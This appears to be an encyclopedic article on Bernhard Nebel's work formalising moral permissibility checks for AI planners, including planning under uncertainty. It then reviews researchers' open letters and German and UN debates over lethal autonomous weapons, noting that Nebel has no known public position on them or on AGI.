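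The verdict also depends on how the modeller writes the actions. If a move is "go right", the shortened plan works as just described. If it is "go from square 2 to square 3", the player is on the wrong square after the missing step, so the program skips the remaining moves. The crash then looks unavoidable, and the program judges the same behaviour permissible. Benninger regards the first version as correct, but preparing that model for the planner took 32.9 seconds instead of 0.07, so he used the second for his main tests.

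The test can also be too lenient. It handles a lamp and a candle correctly because both belong to the plan, but it fails when a second cause lies outside the plan. If a robot knocks a man down a shaft moments before a falling beam would have killed him, he dies in every rerun, so the do-no-harm principle permits the shove. The modeller could add "killed by the robot" as a separate fact, but would then be supplying the answer the test is meant to produce. Lindner and colleagues construct an abstract case in which a plan passes the do-no-harm test because the harm would occur anyway, but fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test because it uses that harm as a means. The do-no-instrumental-harm principle is therefore not simply a more lenient version of the do-no-harm principle.

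People still have to supply the utilities, as in HERA. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model helps a user turn a broad principle, such as beneficence, into a form a planner can use. This may save much of the modelling work, but the user still has to judge whether the result captures the principle.

### Uncertain outcomes and several theories at once

The plan-level definitions also assume that every action has a predictable result. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and lets several moral theories apply at once. Its program returns a policy, which specifies an action for each state and time, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot adjust to chance outcomes.

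Their example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so his overall chance of dying is 84%. If he steals the insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing. A second theory always forbids stealing.

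The program combines the two using a procedure adapted from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson, which involves imagining looking back on a decision from each possible outcome. An outcome counts against a policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy could have turned out better and there was reason beforehand to expect that it would. The program adds up the probabilities of these outcomes and chooses the policy with the lowest score. Waiting scores 0.84, because every outcome in which Hal dies counts against it under utilitarianism. Stealing scores 1.0, because every outcome involves a theft. Hal should therefore wait if the theories are ranked equally, although he should steal under utilitarianism alone.

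In a longer version, Hal has to survive 200 minutes with a 60% risk of death every ten minutes, so waiting is almost certainly fatal. When the ban on stealing ranks equally with Hal's and Carla's welfare, the program now chooses theft, with a score of 0.237. If the ban makes an exception for compensation, the score falls to 0.147 and Hal leaves as much money as he can. If Carla's welfare ranks first, Hal must wait.

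This is an advance on a program that gives one verdict per principle and leaves the choice to someone else. But people still supply the probabilities, the utilities and the ranking, and none of the theories in the experiment distinguishes harm as a means from harm as a side effect. Running time also remains a problem. The longer example took less than 60 milliseconds, but it has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the running time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems.

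Other recent work addresses what a robot should do when no plan is permissible, as in the trolley case under the Asimovian principle. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) assigns penalties for breaking rules, so that a self-driving car with an urgent goal and no fully compliant route can choose a less serious violation over a worse one. But this brings back numerical penalties, which cannot distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect.

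*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) keeps the strict filter but lets people add exceptions to the rules or override earlier ones as they go. The program resolves any conflicts and executes a plan only if it can prove the plan permissible under the current norms. Even an obligation only permits a plan that the agent has already chosen, so an obligation to rescue people would allow a robot to pull the lever but would not prompt it to do so.

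## Nebel's public positions on autonomous weapons, AI hype and AGI

The programs that Nebel worked on can reject a plan because it would hurt someone. Whether a machine should ever decide to kill is a separate question, and many AI researchers have opposed lethal autonomous weapons in open letters. Once activated, these weapons select and attack human targets without a further human decision.

Nebel's part in that debate is hard to establish. No known article, interview or speech of his addresses such weapons. He is not among the 57 signatories of a 2018 letter to the South Korean university KAIST, and it is unconfirmed whether he signed any of the other appeals. Even a confirmed signature would show only that he agreed with the text, not his reasons for agreeing.

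### What Nebel has said about machines that make decisions

Nebel came closest to a public position in the abstract of a talk at the University of Rostock. In *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, he wrote that research on planning had so far focused mainly on generating plans that are optimal or at least good enough. He added that if planning systems make decisions that matter to people, one should also consider the ethical consequences of their plans.

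This demand for an ethical check would cover a program that plans military strikes. But it does not settle whether a machine may act without human approval once its plan passes the check, so both supporters of autonomous weapons and those who want to ban them could accept it.

In 2021 Nebel also taught a seminar on AI and ethics with Felix Lindner, by then a junior professor in Ulm, and the Freiburg philosopher Oliver Müller. The University of Freiburg reading list includes texts on whether machines can be moral agents, whether they can be moral patients (beings that others can wrong) and whether robots should have rights. Teachers assign texts they disagree with, so the list does not show what Nebel himself believes.

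### The letters of 2015 and 2018

The best-known appeal is the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which was presented at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence and has more than 34,000 signatures. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria, but excludes cruise missiles and drones for which a human pilot makes every targeting decision.

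The signatories' main argument was that autonomous weapons would spread widely. They expected these weapons to become feasible within years, and thought an arms race would be virtually inevitable if one major military power pressed ahead with them. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-obtain materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords. The signatories therefore called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They also worried that a public backlash against AI weapons could harm their own field and deprive society of the benefits of AI.

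Research like Nebel's does not answer this argument. Even if someone wrote a program that judged every attack perfectly, a warlord who wanted to kill an ethnic group would leave it out of the weapons.

The word "offensive" drew criticism within days. Hans-Jörg Kreowski and Aaron Lye, writing in FIfF-Kommunikation (2015), the magazine of a German association of computer scientists for peace, welcomed the initiative but objected that defensive autonomous weapons raise the same problems and that nobody can tell whether many weapons are offensive or defensive. They also doubted that a ban would be enough, because armies depend on people to develop the technology, and wanted an appeal to those people as well.

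The KAIST letter was such an appeal, backed by the threat of a boycott. In February 2018 KAIST opened a research centre on defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. According to press reports, the centre was to join the global competition to develop autonomous arms. In the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, researchers from 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until the president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. He gave it quickly, and they called off the boycott. The episode shows that researchers can extract a promise from a university that depends on international collaboration, but an arms company or a ministry has much less to lose from such a boycott.

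Three people at German institutions signed. One was Wolfram Burgard, a professor of robotics at Freiburg and a colleague of Nebel's, so their positions are easy to confuse. Burgard gave his reasons in the University of Freiburg's *Preventing Autonomous Combat Robots*. He explained that the sensors and software that let a car drive itself could also steer a tank, and that almost everything in AI has this double use. He concluded that researchers must state clearly which uses they support and which they reject.

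### Germany in November 2021

After the 2021 German election, the Social Democrats (SPD), the Greens and the liberal FDP negotiated a coalition. Two groups of researchers used the opportunity to publish letters on 1 November.

One letter appeared in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. The signatories urged politicians to initiate an international treaty on autonomous weapons that target humans, according to the campaign site Autonomous Weapons Systems (2021). *Dismantling the apparatus of domination?*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, reports that more than 140 AI researchers signed. The essay quotes a sentence, also found in the 2015 letter, that compares AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building weapons.

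The essay criticizes this comparison. Much like Burgard, it starts from the fact that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, but it concludes that researchers cannot maintain the distinction they want to draw. It also objects that warnings about killer robots distract from harms AI already causes, such as intensified surveillance and badly paid data work. One of its examples, though, gives Burgard some support. The VFRAME project trains image recognition to find cluster munitions in videos from the war in Syria, so that human rights researchers can document their use. Weapons also rely on image recognition, so the difference here lies in the purpose.

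The other letter went further. Its text, printed as FIfF-Kommunikation's *Die Bewaffnung von Drohnen für die Bundeswehr stoppen* (2021), calls on the parties not to arm the German military's drones at all, even with a human pilot in charge. The initiative came mainly from researchers at Oxford. Their reasoning turns on verification:

1. Any modern armed drone that a human pilots remotely is one software update away from being a fully autonomous weapon.
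2. Nobody can prove from outside whether it has had that update. The signatories cite a suspected autonomous drone attack in Libya, which the United Nations reported in 2021 but could not confirm.
3. A ban on autonomy alone would therefore be very hard to enforce, whereas states can decide not to arm drones and can monitor one another's compliance.

This deals with a practical difficulty that the 2015 letter leaves open. A major drawback is that the ban would also cover drones whose pilots approve every strike. The signatories accept this also because they think piloted drones have already lowered the threshold for using force and made extrajudicial killings easier. But the argument from software updates is hard to limit to drones, since it seems to apply to any weapon that a computer can aim and fire.

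In the same month, the FBKI, the AI section of Germany's computer science society, issued a statement listed in its *Statements of the Chapter* as "AI experts and scientists against autonomous lethal weapon systems". The statement records the section's opposition but doesn't establish that Nebel shared it, even though the section headed the jury that honoured him in 2019.

| Text | Demand | Nebel's connection |
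|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2015 | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | Signature unconfirmed |
| KAIST letter, 2018 | No development of autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control at KAIST | Not among the signatories |
| Letter in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine*, 2021 | A treaty on autonomous weapons that target humans | Signature unconfirmed |
| Drone appeal, 2021 | No armed drones for the German military; outlaw armed drones and autonomous weapons | Signature unconfirmed |
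| FBKI statement, 2021 | Opposes lethal autonomous weapons | Authorship unconfirmed |

### The case for autonomy in weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons point above all to speed. A remotely controlled weapon has to send data to its operator and wait for a decision. The German parliament's technology assessment office (TAB) explains in *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020) that an autonomous weapon avoids both delays. This is why every technologically advanced country is working on such weapons.

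Humans are too slow for some tasks. *Waffensystemautonomie*, a paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats, gives the example of shooting down incoming munitions. The German military already uses autonomy in its Patriot air defence missiles and on its frigates, and the paper recommends that it continue to do so. According to the paper, autonomy in weapons is neither new nor bad in itself, but it needs to be regulated.

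Much of this is compatible with the letters. A system that destroys a missile in flight is defensive and does not aim at a person, so neither the ban proposed in 2015 nor a treaty on weapons that target humans would cover it. The disagreement is about speed in attacks on people, which the signatories of the drone appeal regard as a danger. They argue that if a false alarm activates an autonomous weapon, nobody will be able to stop the escalation that follows.

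Another argument for autonomous weapons is that they might kill fewer civilians. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has long held that a robot could respect the laws of war better than soldiers do, because it feels neither fear nor anger and need not shoot first to protect itself. The signatories of the drone appeal reply that algorithms are often unreliable and opaque when used in real situations with real data. That was a fair description in 2021, but AI has improved a great deal since. The signatories also argue that killing should never be automatic, however accurate the machine, because a machine processes a human being as a long list of numbers and does not understand what a life is worth.

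Arkin's proposal would require a program that checks attacks against ethical rules. The principles that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel formalised suggest what that involves. Suppose a plan's goal is to remove a threat, and it does so by killing a fighter. The do-no-harm principle and the doctrine of double effect can permit this only if someone assigns his death a utility of zero or more. Someone must therefore decide beforehand whose deaths count as harm, and the program must then recognise those people correctly on a battlefield. This follows from the definitions, but Nebel is not known to have made the argument himself.

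### Where regulation stands

The German appeals had a modest effect. The coalition agreement of November 2021 rejected "lethal autonomous weapon systems that are completely removed from human control" and promised to work for their international rejection. Opinions differed on how much this commitment mattered. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Claß, in *Link zu dem in den Medien diskutierten Offenen Brief*, told colleagues in the computer science society that the government had adopted the society's goal. The society had called for outlawing lethal autonomous weapons in its positions for the election, and its sections for AI and for computing and society had published a statement on the subject in 2019.

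The campaigners Küchenmeister, Brakel and Pletsch (2021) were less satisfied. In *New German “Traffic Light Coalition” Ambivalent About Legally Binding Action*, they pointed out that the agreement avoided the terms "meaningful human control" and "legally binding", although the SPD and the Greens had promised during the election campaign to clearly support a binding ban. Their reading is more convincing, because a weapon that an officer launches and can still recall is not "completely removed" from human control, even if it chooses its victims itself. The coalition broke up in November 2024, so its agreement no longer commits the government.

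A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Berlin research institute SWP (2022) saw hardly any chance of agreement there as long as Russia maintained its position, and advised Germany to prepare for talks in other forums. It also noted that Germany, unlike France, had no national position on autonomous weapons.

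The UN General Assembly in New York has since become such a forum. Before it took up the subject in October 2025, 34 academics appealed to world leaders in the Potsdam Call, which they sent to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock. Baerbock had been foreign minister in the coalition that the German researchers lobbied in 2021. CircleID's *Learning from History*, which reprints the call, reports that Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, want an agreement by the end of 2026. As of early December 2026, less than a month remains. The Geneva group decides by consensus, so an agreement there would need the consent of Russia and every other state developing these weapons.

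### ChatGPT, hype and AGI

No public statements by Nebel about ChatGPT, AI hype or the timing of AGI have come to light. His short introduction to the field, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, written with Günther Görz, came out in 2003, 19 years before ChatGPT, so it cannot document his view of today's language models.

Nebel's view of AGI can't be inferred from his research. Much of his work proves that certain problems are intractable in the worst case, but this doesn't imply that he doubts machines will ever match people, because the proofs apply to every general method of solving these problems, including whatever method people use. AGI would only have to do as well as people, and FF showed how much a program can achieve on tasks that are easier than the worst case.

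A one-line answer from Nebel about AGI would also be unclear, because two experts can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether it counts as AGI. The moderator of the Science Media Center's *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025), a press briefing held the week after OpenAI presented GPT-5, remarked that nobody has settled what the term means.
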